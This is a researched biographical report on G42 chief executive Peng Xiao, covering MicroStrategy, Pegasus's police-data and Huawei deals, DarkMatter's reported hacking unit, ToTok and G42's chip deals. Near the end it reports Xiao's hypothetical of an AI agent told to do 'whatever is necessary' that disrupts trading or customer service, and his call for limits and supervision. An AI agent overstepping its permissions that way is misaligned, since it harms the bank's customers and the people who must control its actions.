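# Peng Xiao's career: from MicroStrategy to chief executive of G42

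## Education and fifteen years at MicroStrategy, 1999–2014

Peng Xiao is the group chief executive of G42 (Group 42 Holding), an Abu Dhabi technology holding company that builds and runs artificial intelligence systems, data centres and cloud services. He has held the job since the company began in 2018, according to Forbes Middle East's *TOP TECH CEOs* (2026), and still held it on 1 June 2026, the date of BusinessToday's *Peng Xiao, Group CEO, G42* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, according to Gordon's *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (2023), and also chairs it. Before G42, Xiao ran Pegasus, a data-analytics company in Abu Dhabi, and before that he spent more than fifteen years at MicroStrategy, a Virginia software company now called Strategy.

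The most reliable facts about Xiao's American years come from MicroStrategy's filings with the US securities regulator. The most useful is the *Proxy Statement* (2013), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, which includes a short career history of each executive officer. Xiao was 39 that April, the youngest of the six officers. The company listed three degrees for him, without years: a B.S. in computer science and a B.A. in international business, both from Hawaii Pacific University, and an M.A. in international affairs from George Washington University.

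Xiao's only earlier employer in that history is Bond and Pecaro, a strategic consulting firm, where Xiao was head of IT operations. The move to MicroStrategy came in April 1999, at the age of about 25. The posts there ran as follows (the end date of the last one comes from a later filing):

| Dates | Post at MicroStrategy |
| --- | --- |
| April 1999 – May 2006 | Various positions in the information systems department |
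| May 2006 – December 2007 | Vice president and chief information officer |
| December 2007 – February 2012 | Executive vice president and chief information officer |
| March 2012 – October 2012 | Executive vice president, network and applications engineering |
| October 2012 – November 2014 | Senior executive vice president and chief technology officer |

### Running the company's own systems

Xiao spent nearly thirteen of those years on MicroStrategy's internal computing. A chief information officer looks after the machines, networks and programs that a company's own staff use, and mostly has to keep them working, secure and affordable. Running product engineering at a software company is a different job. The person in charge has to decide what programs to build for sale, get them finished and keep them ahead of competitors, so someone can be a very good chief information officer without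 ever having shipped a product.

In the Datamation interview *MicroStrategy Reaps Virtualization's Benefits with Software Defined Data Center*, Alex Freixas, the vice president for worldwide information systems, describes the department's work at the end of Xiao's time there. MicroStrategy had trouble scaling its systems in 2010, and in November 2011 it launched a private cloud, a pool of its own hardware that VMware software divides into virtual machines on request.

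MicroStrategy's programmers were among the first to use the company's cloud. Every night the company merged ten or more branches of its source code, and every morning engineers spent 90 minutes installing the result. With the cloud, they picked a version from a catalogue and waited 10 to 15 minutes. Support staff could copy a customer's configuration in 11 minutes instead of an hour, and sales staff could have a trial system ready for a prospective customer in 45 minutes. MicroStrategy then applied what it had learned to a hosted version of its analytics software, which new customers could use within 48 hours of signing a contract.

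By the end, an internal department was helping to build a product for sale. Xiao was chief information officer when the private cloud launched and for about three months afterwards. This may have been his route into product work, but that is a guess, since Datamation does not mention him and Freixas explains the engineering.

Xiao also gave part of his time to Angel.com, a subsidiary outside MicroStrategy's core business. MicroStrategy granted options in Angel.com to executives who did this work, and Xiao was one of three it named. It sold Angel.com in March 2013 for about $111 million and paid out the options in cash.

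### The move into products in 2012

In March 2012, Xiao became head of "network and applications engineering". In MicroStrategy's annual report for that year, Michael Saylor, the founder and chief executive, wrote of "application networks" such as Facebook and Google, and used "applications" for three new products called Usher, Alert and Wisdom. Xiao's new job was therefore probably engineering those products rather than more internal IT work.

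In October 2012 MicroStrategy reorganised its management, changing the duties of every executive officer except Saylor, and Xiao became chief technology officer. Jeffrey Bedell, the executive vice president for technology, left in March 2013. The company did not say that Xiao had taken over Bedell's work, though the titles and timing suggest he did.

Xiao's bonuses also show his rise in standing. MicroStrategy awarded its executives long-term bonuses worth a set percentage of the operating income of its core analytics business. Xiao's share was 0.33% for 2010, 0.50% for 2011 and 2012, and 0.66% for 2013, his first full year as chief technology officer. His 2013 share was the same as the chief financial officer's and higher than the chief operating officer's 0.45%.

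### What MicroStrategy sold

MicroStrategy made its money from business intelligence software, which lets an organisation query, chart and report on its own data. The software connects to the databases where a company keeps its transactions, some larger than a petabyte (a thousand terabytes), and to smaller sources such as spreadsheets. A manager selects options on the screen, and the software queries the data and shows the result as a report or dashboard in a web browser, in office software or on a phone. Customers included Chipotle, RE/MAX and the treasury department of Buenos Aires. Revenue in 2012 was $594.6 million, up 5.8% from 2011, and net income was $20.5 million.

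The company counted seven product lines that year. Two of them, the analytics platform and its mobile counterpart, brought in the vast majority of revenue together with related support and services. There was also a full cloud version of the platform, and a simpler one called Express for departments and small businesses without IT staff. The other three were the new applications:

- Usher put a person's identity on a phone, in place of employee badges, keys and passwords.
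- Alert was a shopping application that a retailer could offer to its customers, with promotions, a product finder, payment and receipts.
- Wisdom analysed data from Facebook, chiefly the pages that people had "liked", to tell companies about the tastes of their customers.

Neither these three nor Express earned significant revenue in 2011 or 2012. Outside observers were interested but unsure. A writer for Mobile Marketing Magazine mistook Usher for a way to manage Facebook invitations and deleted it, but changed their mind the next morning after Mark LaRow, MicroStrategy's vice president of product, explained on stage that it was meant to verify identity (*Ushering in a New Era of Mobile ID*). Industry analysts at ISG Research (2013) thought Usher had the right aim but might spread slowly, because data about a phone's owner is hard to separate from data about the phone. They also doubted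 how much Facebook "likes" could help marketers, and thought the company was making a lot of bets for its size.

By January 2014 MicroStrategy said it sold four platforms: analytics, mobile, identity (Usher) and loyalty (Alert). Wisdom was no longer on the list. The main launch that month was PRIME, a service that keeps very large data sets in the working memory of many machines, so that queries do not have to wait for disks. Tech Monitor reported that PRIME had come partly out of work for Facebook, whose chief information officer, Tim Campos, described a system holding 175 billion rows of data with an average response time under three seconds. At first PRIME was available only in MicroStrategy's own cloud. ISG Research's *MicroStrategy Reveals New Generation of Analytics for Cloud and Mobile Computing* (2014) suggested that this might draw attention to the company's cloud business, which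 it still needed to make known.

### What Xiao worked on personally

PRIME arrived fifteen months into Xiao's time as chief technology officer. One official biography, SALT's *Peng Xiao*, credits Xiao with leading R&D for the "entire product portfolio" and more than 1,000 engineers. As the top technical executive, Xiao likely had some responsibility for the products, but holding that post does not establish who designed what.

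Patents are better evidence, although the name is common. Patent Leaderboard's *Peng Xiao* lists 80 US patents that plainly belong to many different people, with owners ranging from Alibaba to a maker of welding equipment. The site lists eleven under MicroStrategy. The total is thirteen, under nine titles, when patents are identified by co-inventors known to have worked with MicroStrategy, such as Saylor and Hector Vazquez, and an earlier grant from Patent Leaderboard's *Andrew T. Foy* is added.

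Five of the nine titles concern identity and login: *Electronic signatures*, *Witnessing documents*, *User enrollment and authentication*, *Context-aware validation* and *Acquiring client device data*. Two more, *Targeted content delivery* and *Identification of subgroup interests*, are about marketing. The last two, *Content sharing technology* and *Finding users*, are harder to classify from the title alone.

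*Witnessing documents* (Saylor, Vazquez and colleagues, 2015) is the clearest of the identity patents, and Xiao is one of its four inventors. MicroStrategy filed a first version on 30 November 2012, weeks after Xiao became chief technology officer. The patent describes a way for one person to have a second person witness an electronic contract. The witness's phone displays a credential, for instance as a code to scan, or transmits it by ultrasound or Wi-Fi. The first person's device picks up the credential and sends it to a server with information about the contract. The server checks that the credential is genuine and belongs to the witness, and it can also request confirmation from the witness's phone. If the checks succeed, the server attaches a badge to the contract.

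The server can also compute a digest of the badged document, a short string that would change if anyone altered the text. A third party who later receives the contract can submit a digest of that copy, and a match confirms that the document is intact and that the witness witnessed it. The claims name no product, but the system they describe closely resembles Usher, which offered phone-based credentials verified by a server.

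Wisdom also has a corresponding patent, *Identification of subgroup interests* (DiDomenico, Aldrete and colleagues, 2016), which MicroStrategy applied for in May 2013 and which again lists Xiao as one of four inventors. The method starts with a set of social network users and the pages they have endorsed. It selects a subgroup, such as women under 30 in one city, and calculates how likely its members are to endorse each page compared with everyone else in the set. In a hypothetical case where 10% of the subgroup and 2% of the others endorse a page, members are five times as likely to endorse it. This comparison identifies the subgroup's distinctive interests, whereas a plain count would mostly find pages that are popular with everybody. The system then selects content to match those interests.

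The US patent office granted all thirteen patents after Xiao had left, between February 2015 and July 2019, mostly because examination takes a long time. The company filed the application for the later of the two patents titled *Acquiring client device data* (Angelov and Xiao, 2017) on 26 October 2015, ten months after Xiao's departure. The office granted the earlier patent the next day, so the later application was probably a continuation, which reuses an older invention and keeps its inventors. Patent Leaderboard's *Microstrategy Incorporated* ranked Xiao fourth among the company's inventors in 2016, with six patents, and Saylor first, with thirteen.

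None of the nine titles appears to concern the query and reporting engine that earned most of the money, which fits the reading that Xiao's March 2012 job was about the new applications. This evidence is limited, because a patent doesn't show how its inventors divided the work, Saylor shares eight of the thirteen, and plenty of engineering is never patented. At most, I would conclude that Xiao helped design the identity and marketing products. There is little evidence that he personally contributed to the analytics platform.

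No keynote or press interview by Xiao from these years has come to light. Saylor, Campos and MicroStrategy's president, Paul Zolfaghari, spoke to the press about PRIME, and MicroStrategy (2014) quoted Saylor in its announcement of the product. When MicroStrategy (2014) advertised that January's annual conference in Las Vegas, it named Saylor and several customers as speakers but not Xiao, its chief technology officer. The conference had more than 130 sessions, so Xiao may well have spoken at one.

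### Departure

Xiao was chief technology officer for just over two years. Timothy Lang replaced him on 19 November 2014 and Xiao's employment ended on 15 December, according to MicroStrategy's *Form 8-K* (2014), the notice that US listed companies file when a senior officer leaves. In an agreement dated 17 December, MicroStrategy promised to pay Xiao $115,000 and six months of health insurance premiums, and Xiao gave up any bonus or other variable pay for 2014. MicroStrategy's executives did not generally have severance contracts, so the two sides presumably negotiated these terms for his departure.

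Xiao may also have lost his long-term bonuses by leaving when he did. MicroStrategy paid these about three years after the year they covered, and generally only to people who had stayed until then. Under those terms, Xiao left about two weeks too early to collect his 2011 bonus of $104,330, and the bonuses for 2012 and 2013 were due even later. The company did not report whether it made an exception, why it changed its chief technology officer, or whether Xiao had resigned.

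## Running Pegasus, DarkMatter's data-analytics company in Abu Dhabi

After MicroStrategy, Xiao moved to the UAE to work for DarkMatter, a new Emirati cybersecurity company, and ran its data-analytics subsidiary, Pegasus. Asia Times reports that he was chief executive of Pegasus from 2015 to 2018. Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, also puts the move in 2015, but describes him as head of DarkMatter's artificial intelligence division.

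Both accounts are short and were written years later, and Asia Times dates Xiao's start as MicroStrategy's chief technology officer to 1999, thirteen years too early. The earliest document found from the period that names Xiao as chief executive of Pegasus is a press release of 18 December 2016. The move probably happened in 2015, but the month is unknown, and Xiao may have started in another post.

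### DarkMatter and its data company

Faisal Al Bannai, who had built up the mobile phone reseller Axiom Telecom, formed DarkMatter in 2015, according to the Associated Press (2018). His father was a retired major general in the Dubai police. DarkMatter launched publicly that November at a Dubai conference on city technology. It sold network defence, encryption and secure communications, and later its own secure phone. It had more than 400 staff in 2016 and about 650 by early 2018, with research centres in China, Finland and Toronto.

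Accounts differ on how independent DarkMatter was of the state. Al Bannai told the Associated Press that it was entirely privately held, though government agencies made up 80% of its customers. Its spokesman, Kevin Healy, said in The Intercept's *Spies for Hire* (2016) that it received no funding from the UAE. But its offices were two floors from the country's electronic intelligence agency, and WIRED's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune* describes it as "effectively an Emirati state-owned firm".

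Pegasus had its own chief executive and website, and DarkMatter's press releases called it "a DarkMatter company". Xiao therefore ran a subsidiary while Al Bannai ran the parent. Kris Yotam wiki's *G42 (company)* calls Xiao the former head of DarkMatter, which appears to be a mistake. UNAM's *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, a Spanish summary of a New York Times article, points out that the company has no connection with the Pegasus phone spyware sold by the Israeli firm NSO Group.

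Pegasus also opened a subsidiary in China, Pegasus Technology Beijing, in 2015, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. The magazine found Xiao listed as the subsidiary's executive director but could not establish what the subsidiary did.

### How a police data platform works

DarkMatter advertised Pegasus's main product as an "all-source Big Data platform" that could process billions of data points a day, but gave few technical details. Platforms of this type generally work as follows:

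1. The software copies records from separate systems into one store. For a police force these might be case files, vehicle registrations, phone records and camera footage. Each system has its own format, so the software converts names, dates and places into a common one.
2. It links records that seem to concern the same person, vehicle or place. Identity numbers make this easy. Names are harder, because people share them and clerks spell them differently, so the software weighs other clues such as a date of birth, an address or a phone number.
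3. An investigator searches the linked records. Typing in a number plate might bring up the car's owner, the owner's phones and addresses, the places where cameras have seen the car, and the people who were often there at the same time.
4. The investigator can also leave a search running. The software checks each new record as it arrives and sends an alert when, say, a wanted car passes a camera.

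The second step, linking, matters most because the searches and alerts depend on accurate links. It is also error-prone, as the list of 80 US patents under the name "Peng Xiao" shows on a small scale. If a platform handles a billion records a day and attaches one in a million to the wrong person, it makes 1,000 false links daily.

Pegasus's work was quite different from most of what MicroStrategy sold. Retailers use business intelligence software to see how their shops are doing and seldom need to know about any one customer, whereas police forces often want to pick out one person, using data that person may not know the police have.

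### The agreement with Dubai Police, December 2016

On 18 December 2016, DarkMatter (2016) announced that Pegasus had signed a memorandum of understanding with Dubai Police. Such a memorandum states an intention to cooperate and usually does not bind either party to buy or deliver anything. Pegasus was to provide a data platform, build custom analytic tools on it, and help the police develop and manage their own data capabilities. The stated aim was to solve and prevent crime "in both the physical and virtual worlds". DarkMatter did not say which records the police would connect, how long they would keep them or who could search them.

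Xiao said the growth of data was overwhelming many organisations, but that Dubai Police had "seized it as an opportunity to develop a competitive advantage". This is ordinary sales language, and he did not say how the platform worked or what limits it would have.

The agreement came out of Dubai Future Accelerators, a government programme that paired technology companies with city departments for twelve weeks. The head of the foundation behind the programme said 19 of the 30 companies signed commercial agreements, worth $33.5 million in total. DarkMatter did not say how much Pegasus's agreement was worth.

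The memorandum seems to have become a contract, since the Associated Press reported in February 2018 that Pegasus "now has" a big data contract with Dubai Police. An example Al Bannai gave the AP of what the technology might do suggested that the police could pool hours of surveillance video to track anyone in the emirate. He said that DarkMatter chose its clients carefully but left ethical decisions about privacy and surveillance to them. The sources found for this report do not document a working system, its cost or any use of it by the police.

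### The agreement with Huawei, April 2017

Four months later Pegasus signed a memorandum with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, at a Huawei conference in Dubai on public safety technology. The two companies planned to develop and sell "smart and safe city" systems together, according to the press release that Zawya (2017) carried.

Huawei brought its Public Safety Cloud, a set of computing services for police and other public security agencies that included video storage, command centres and data management. It also brought FusionInsight, its software for storing and processing large data sets. Pegasus brought the analytics that would run on top. Huawei's director for public safety products, Sun Zhenjian, said the policing part of the cloud was for "data aggregation, storage, processing, exchange, and sharing", and Pegasus could improve these functions.

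Xiao called the memorandum "a significant step forward in our partnership programme" and said that Pegasus would bring its analytics and smart city applications to Huawei's platform. The advantage for Pegasus is easy to see, since Huawei already sold to police forces in many countries. Xiao also called the deal "a fundamental development in helping secure Internet of Things ecosystems everywhere", which is a lot to claim for a memorandum. (The Internet of Things means networked devices such as cameras and sensors.)

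UNAM's summary of the New York Times describes Xiao's dealings with Huawei as agreements to develop surveillance technology. The press release did not use the word "surveillance", but the word fits a system that pools video and police records. The agreement shows that Xiao was willing to work with Huawei years before G42 broke with the company, but it is not evidence that Pegasus and Huawei put a surveillance system into use. No joint product, customer or installation has come to light.

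### DarkMatter's hacking work

While Pegasus was publicly signing these agreements, journalists were investigating another part of DarkMatter. In 2016 The Intercept reported, citing more than five sources, that DarkMatter or a subsidiary was recruiting hackers to break into devices and track people across the UAE. Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher who interviewed for a job and turned it down, described a plan to place probes around cities and infect every phone near a target. Healy denied that DarkMatter did any such work and said no one from the company had interviewed Margaritelli. In 2018 Al Bannai told the Associated Press that DarkMatter did not take part in hacking. He acknowledged hiring former employees of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, but said they were hired for their experience.

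Reuters published much more detailed evidence in a December 2019 investigation, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2019), that drew on more than 10,000 internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. It traced a secret Emirati hacking unit, which Americans called Project Raven, back to 2008. American contractors had built the unit to track terrorists, but its targets came to include dissidents, rival governments and officials of FIFA, the world football body. Near the end of 2015 the UAE cancelled the contract of CyberPoint, the Maryland company then running the unit, and hired DarkMatter. CyberPoint's chief executive warned the American staff that they would lose their US authorisation if they stayed on, but more than a dozen stayed.

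A former operative told Reuters that the unit, while under DarkMatter, tried to break into the email of foreign diplomats at the United Nations in New York. A former operative also said that in 2017 it hacked the email of Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist whom Saudi Arabia later jailed. DarkMatter replied that it was unaware of the findings or of any improper actions by the company.

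That denial is hard to accept given what followed. In September 2021, three former NSA operatives who had worked on the project agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million to settle a US criminal case (Gamie 2026, *Deep diplomacy*). They also gave up their security clearances.

No source found for this report links Xiao personally to the hacking. The investigations by The Intercept and Reuters mention neither Xiao nor Pegasus, and the Associated Press mentions Pegasus only for its police contract. In a letter asking the US commerce secretary to investigate G42, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) accused Xiao of running and having ties to a network of companies that supported human rights abuses. But its evidence linking him to DarkMatter was that he had held leadership posts at Pegasus. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI*,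 another summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, mentions only "previous links" to the company.

Six people told Reuters that DarkMatter kept the hacking unit a close secret and that even some of its executives did not know it existed, so Xiao's seniority does not show whether he knew about it. No source found for this report claims that Pegasus's software handled data from the hacking. Xiao did lead and promote the other side of the business, which sold data analysis to the police.

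### What became of Pegasus

WIRED reports that DarkMatter and Project Raven were broken up and rebranded after the scandal, and that many of their parts and staff ended up at G42. Xiao had also moved to G42, becoming its chief executive in 2018. Nasha Niva reports that he founded G42 from the remains of DarkMatter in 2019, but most sources date the company to 2018. If they are right, G42 existed before Reuters first exposed Project Raven in January 2019, so it cannot have been founded in response to that publicity.

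It is less clear what happened to Pegasus. Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, states that Pegasus became Pax AI, a data company under G42. This is plausible because Pegasus's business and chief executive both fit, but no known company filing or announcement confirms the new name. There is better evidence that the Beijing subsidiary moved to G42, since the House committee listed it in 2024 among G42's subsidiaries and affiliates. The list does not establish when it moved or whether the rest of Pegasus moved with it.

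### ToTok

The name Pax AI matters because of ToTok, a free messaging app that attracted millions of users in 2019, most of them in the UAE. On 22 December that year, the New York Times reported that the app was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The report was based on US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and on the paper's own investigation of the app, according to Fortune (2019). Emirati officials could allegedly use ToTok to track people's conversations, locations, relationships and shared media.

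If the report is right, ToTok did much of what Project Raven had done, without the hacking. The UAE blocked calls on most other chat apps, which gave people a good reason to install ToTok. Users themselves gave the app access to their photos, messages, camera and location. It reportedly collected the location data under the guise of a weather service.

The Times connected the app, ToTok, with two firms from this part of Xiao's career. Its publisher, Breej Holding, was believed to be a front for DarkMatter, and the app also had links to Pax AI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Messaging app ToTok is reportedly a spying tool for the UAE*. WIRED later reported that data from millions of phones flowed to Pax AI, which worked from the same building as the UAE's intelligence agency.

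Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores just before the Times published its report. In early January 2020 one of the app's creators denied that it was a government surveillance tool, and said he had built it from code he bought from YeeCall, a Chinese messaging app. Google restored ToTok the same week, then removed it again in February. Its brief return is weak evidence in ToTok's favour, because an app store can check what data an app collects but not what happens to the data afterwards.

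The Wire China goes further than the other accounts in stating that Xiao and G42 were involved in creating ToTok. Xiao was already running G42 when the app came out, so any part the company played would have been his responsibility as chief executive. No account found describes anything Xiao personally did on the app. A link through Pegasus depends on the unconfirmed report that Pegasus became Pax AI.

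## Chief executive of G42 since 2018, and the board seats that followed

G42 began in June 2018 with a team of 30, according to Business Chief's *Why Manu Jain is the right leader to grow G42 in India*, and Xiao has led it from the start.

Some online reference works also call Xiao the founder, but the official biographies do not. M42 and Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, two healthcare organisations that he chairs, each publish a biography titled *Peng Xiao* that calls him group chief executive. The clinic's biography uses the word "founding" only for his seat on a university board. "First chief executive" is therefore the safer description. A company registration or an announcement from 2018 might show who founded G42 and who appointed Xiao, but neither has turned up.

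### How authority is divided

G42 is a holding company, which means it owns shares in other companies and leaves most of the daily work to them. In 2023 it had nine such companies, including Khazna, which ran data centres, Presight, which analysed large data sets, and AIQ, which built AI for the energy industry with the state oil company, ADNOC. A group chief executive decides which businesses to buy, merge or sell, how to divide money between them, and whether their managers are doing well enough. M42's biography of Xiao lists his duties as setting business and product strategy and overseeing the operating companies, and the clinic's biography adds investment strategy.

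Above Xiao is the board. In most companies the board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest deals and can dismiss the chief executive if things go badly. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also its controlling shareholder, so in practice Xiao can do little of importance without his agreement. The other directors include:

- Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft
- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company
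- Jassem Al Zaabi, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance
- Egon Durban of Silver Lake, a US private equity firm that invested $800 million in 2021
- Martin Edelman
- Xiao himself

Smith's board seat gives Microsoft a say in G42's decisions and knowledge of its plans, but not control. G42 does not publish how its board reaches decisions, so it is hard to tell which decisions were Xiao's own.

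### From 30 staff to 22,000

Business Chief put G42's workforce at more than 22,000 in 2023, about 700 times the original team. Much of that growth came from mergers. In October 2022, G42 and Mubadala agreed to combine their healthcare businesses, and the combined company, M42, began operating in April 2023. M42 has since reported more than 20,000 employees and over 480 clinics in 26 countries, while the whole group had about 25,000 people in 2024. The two figures may not date from the same year, but they suggest that roughly four in five G42 employees work in healthcare, so headcount is a poor measure of the size of its AI business.

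In 2020 Mubadala took a stake in G42 and transferred to it Khazna, a data centre company, and Injazat, an IT services company. Khazna then had three data centres with a capacity of 40 megawatts. A merger with the data centres of the telecoms group e&, agreed in 2021, brought the total to 12 sites and a planned 300 megawatts.

Under Xiao, G42 expanded largely by absorbing businesses that others had built, some of them state-owned. Combining them takes work, but of a different kind from growing a start-up to that size. Accounts of the mergers do not describe what Xiao did in the negotiations.

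### The end of Chinese hardware purchases, December 2023

Xiao praised Pegasus's partnership with Huawei in 2017, and G42 later bought servers and other data centre equipment from the Chinese company. In December 2023 he told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out these purchases, saying, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Confino, 2023).

Xiao gave two reasons. He said the US government and G42's American partners had given the impression that G42 needed to be very cautious, and that it could not deepen those relationships while doing much more with Chinese partners. He also said Chinese companies were "not leaders" in AI. The first reason probably mattered more. A month earlier, the New York Times had reported that US officials were worried about G42's links to China, and Xiao had responded at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi that the company kept sensitive data safe. G42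 also needed advanced American chips, which Washington could withhold.

Xiao's reasoning is better documented for this decision than for any other. He presented it as a commercial choice, although a change of suppliers with such diplomatic consequences must surely have involved Sheikh Tahnoon. The change also extended beyond hardware to investments. In February 2024 G42 said it had sold its investments in China, and a fund associated with it sold a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

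### Microsoft's $1.5 billion, April 2024

Four months after Xiao's announcement, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Smith joined the board, and G42 adopted Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as a main platform for its AI work.

AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) says Xiao "orchestrated" the partnership and describes the break with Chinese suppliers as a result of it. The break came before the partnership, though the two sides may well have been negotiating by December. The Next Web says G42 stripped out Huawei equipment to get Microsoft's money, which is more plausible. As chief executive, Xiao presumably had a large part in the deal, but a short entry in a trade magazine's ranking is weak evidence that he led it.

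Smith later told a G42 summit that the investment was a deliberate commitment to the company and its people, according to Abu Dhabi SME Hub's *Sam Altman, Brad Smith and 2,400+ attendees join G42’s ‘Supercharged’ AI summit*. In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 megawatts of data centre capacity, due by the end of 2026, as part of the $15.2 billion Microsoft has pledged to the UAE for 2023 to 2029.

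### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42 as leader of the consortium that would build it. A photograph in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) shows Xiao beside Trump at a business forum on 16 May, along with Abu Dhabi's crown prince and the head of the Cleveland Clinic.

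G42 announced the first part, Stargate UAE, on 22 May. It is a one-gigawatt cluster, 25 times Khazna's capacity in 2020, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. According to Gulf Business's *Peng Xiao*, Nvidia is to supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems and Cisco is to supply the network and its security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The plan was to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

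The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has changed the plans for the wider campus. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground and with air defences, instead of one site of ten square miles. Two of the sources expected the first phase to continue at its existing site, with extra protection. G42 replied that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review.

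In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase, of 200 megawatts, would start operating before the end of the year. G42 was still giving 2026 as the date in late October. No report found up to 7 December says that the phase has started.

### Permission to buy American chips

Stargate UAE depends on chips that American companies normally need a US Commerce Department licence to ship to the Emirates. Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42 had apparently been left out of the first round of approvals. A spokesperson argued that the company could be trusted to own such chips as well as house them.

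The department approved the export of the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that November. Xiao called this "a defining moment" and promised that G42 would match in the US what it built in the UAE, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* and Bernama's *G42 Welcomes US Authorisation To Export Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2025). The UAE government had also committed to matching investments under its May 2025 agreement with Washington.

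G42 was to run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls approved under Commerce Department guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department statement from that spring that calls the system "already operational".

In July 2026 the US went much further with a rule that lets exporters send advanced AI chips to the UAE without a licence if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Exporters still need a licence in some cases, such as when they know that the chips will train models for Chinese companies for use in military intelligence.

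The approval also lapses on 6 April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 have become US companies by then. If they have not, they must apply to keep their status, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

Xiao's influence on the July decision is difficult to see. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's military partnership with the US, including its support during the Iran war, and to its commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. The UAE is the only country in its new export category that does not belong to the international export control regimes, according to Reuters in Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). This suggests that Washington was rewarding an ally and that G42's compliance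 work was at most part of the reason. No comment by Xiao on the rule has come to light.

In September The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms so that the company could keep its access to chips after April. Such a sale would presumably end Sheikh Tahnoon's control and change whom Xiao answers to.

### Exporting intelligence instead of energy

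Xiao now justifies all this building by arguing that the UAE can reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence rather than energy. He made this argument at the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October 2026, as Abigael (2026) reported for The National in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*. The idea is that electricity is hard to sell to distant countries, but a data centre can use it to run AI models and send the answers anywhere by cable.

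Xiao said that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that this is an estimate of potential reach with no published method, and that G42's announcement of the project names no overseas customers and forecasts no export revenue. Xiao had earlier given Aletihad (2026) nearly the same figure, saying that Abu Dhabi could serve markets "from Singapore to Milan" with little delay.

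He gave more detail in December at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai. He estimated that data centres in the UAE can serve nearly half of Africa with a response time under 100 milliseconds and more than half of Europe in under 60, and can reach Singapore in under 50, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* (2026). The Singapore figure can only be for a one-way trip. The city is nearly 6,000 km away and light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip would take about 60 milliseconds even along a perfectly straight cable.

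Such delays hardly matter for most uses, because a model often takes seconds to write its answer. But this also lets data centres in Europe or India serve many of the same people, so the UAE would have to win customers on price or trust.

Xiao predicted that the cost of intelligence would eventually equal the cost of energy, which would favour a country with plenty of energy. That is a long way off. Using one gigawatt all year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed five US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $440 million a year, or $2.2 billion over five years, whereas Reuters puts the cost of the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster at $30 billion. Chips and buildings would have to become far cheaper before energy prices determined who could sell AI most cheaply.

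Xiao's argument about demand is stronger. He said the world would be short of computing power even if companies stopped training new models, because running existing ones across governments and businesses takes so much of it. G42 had estimated how much computing power each sector in the UAE would need to raise its productivity, and concluded that the country had to build more. That estimate could also weaken the case for exporting computing power, at least for a while, if domestic users take most of the new capacity.

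Xiao also spoke about safety at GITEX. His two priorities for advanced models were aligning them with human values and containing them by limiting their permissions and supervising them. He gave the example of a bank employee who tells an AI agent to do "whatever is necessary" to protect the treasury department. The agent might then disrupt trading or customer service. He therefore wanted clear limits on what agents may do, and extra computing power to supervise them. He expected that serious accidents in cybersecurity or biotechnology might push governments towards a global framework, and said that waiting until 2028 would be too late.

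These concerns are common among AI safety researchers, and they carry some weight coming from the head of a company that is deploying agents. In February, Essaid (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build ‘agent factory’ to manage self-running AI systems* that G42 was developing national infrastructure for AI agents. In Al Bayan's account, Xiao did not say what limits G42 places on its own agents.

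### Other posts

Xiao's other confirmed positions are all in Abu Dhabi, and most are closely tied to G42. Most of the start dates are unknown, so the table gives the best evidence available.

| Body and post | Date evidence | What the body does | Connection with G42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G42, director | No start date found | Governs the group | Xiao is also its chief executive |
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), member | In post by February 2026 | Sets Abu Dhabi's policy, research and investment strategy for AI | Its secretary general, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is a G42 director |
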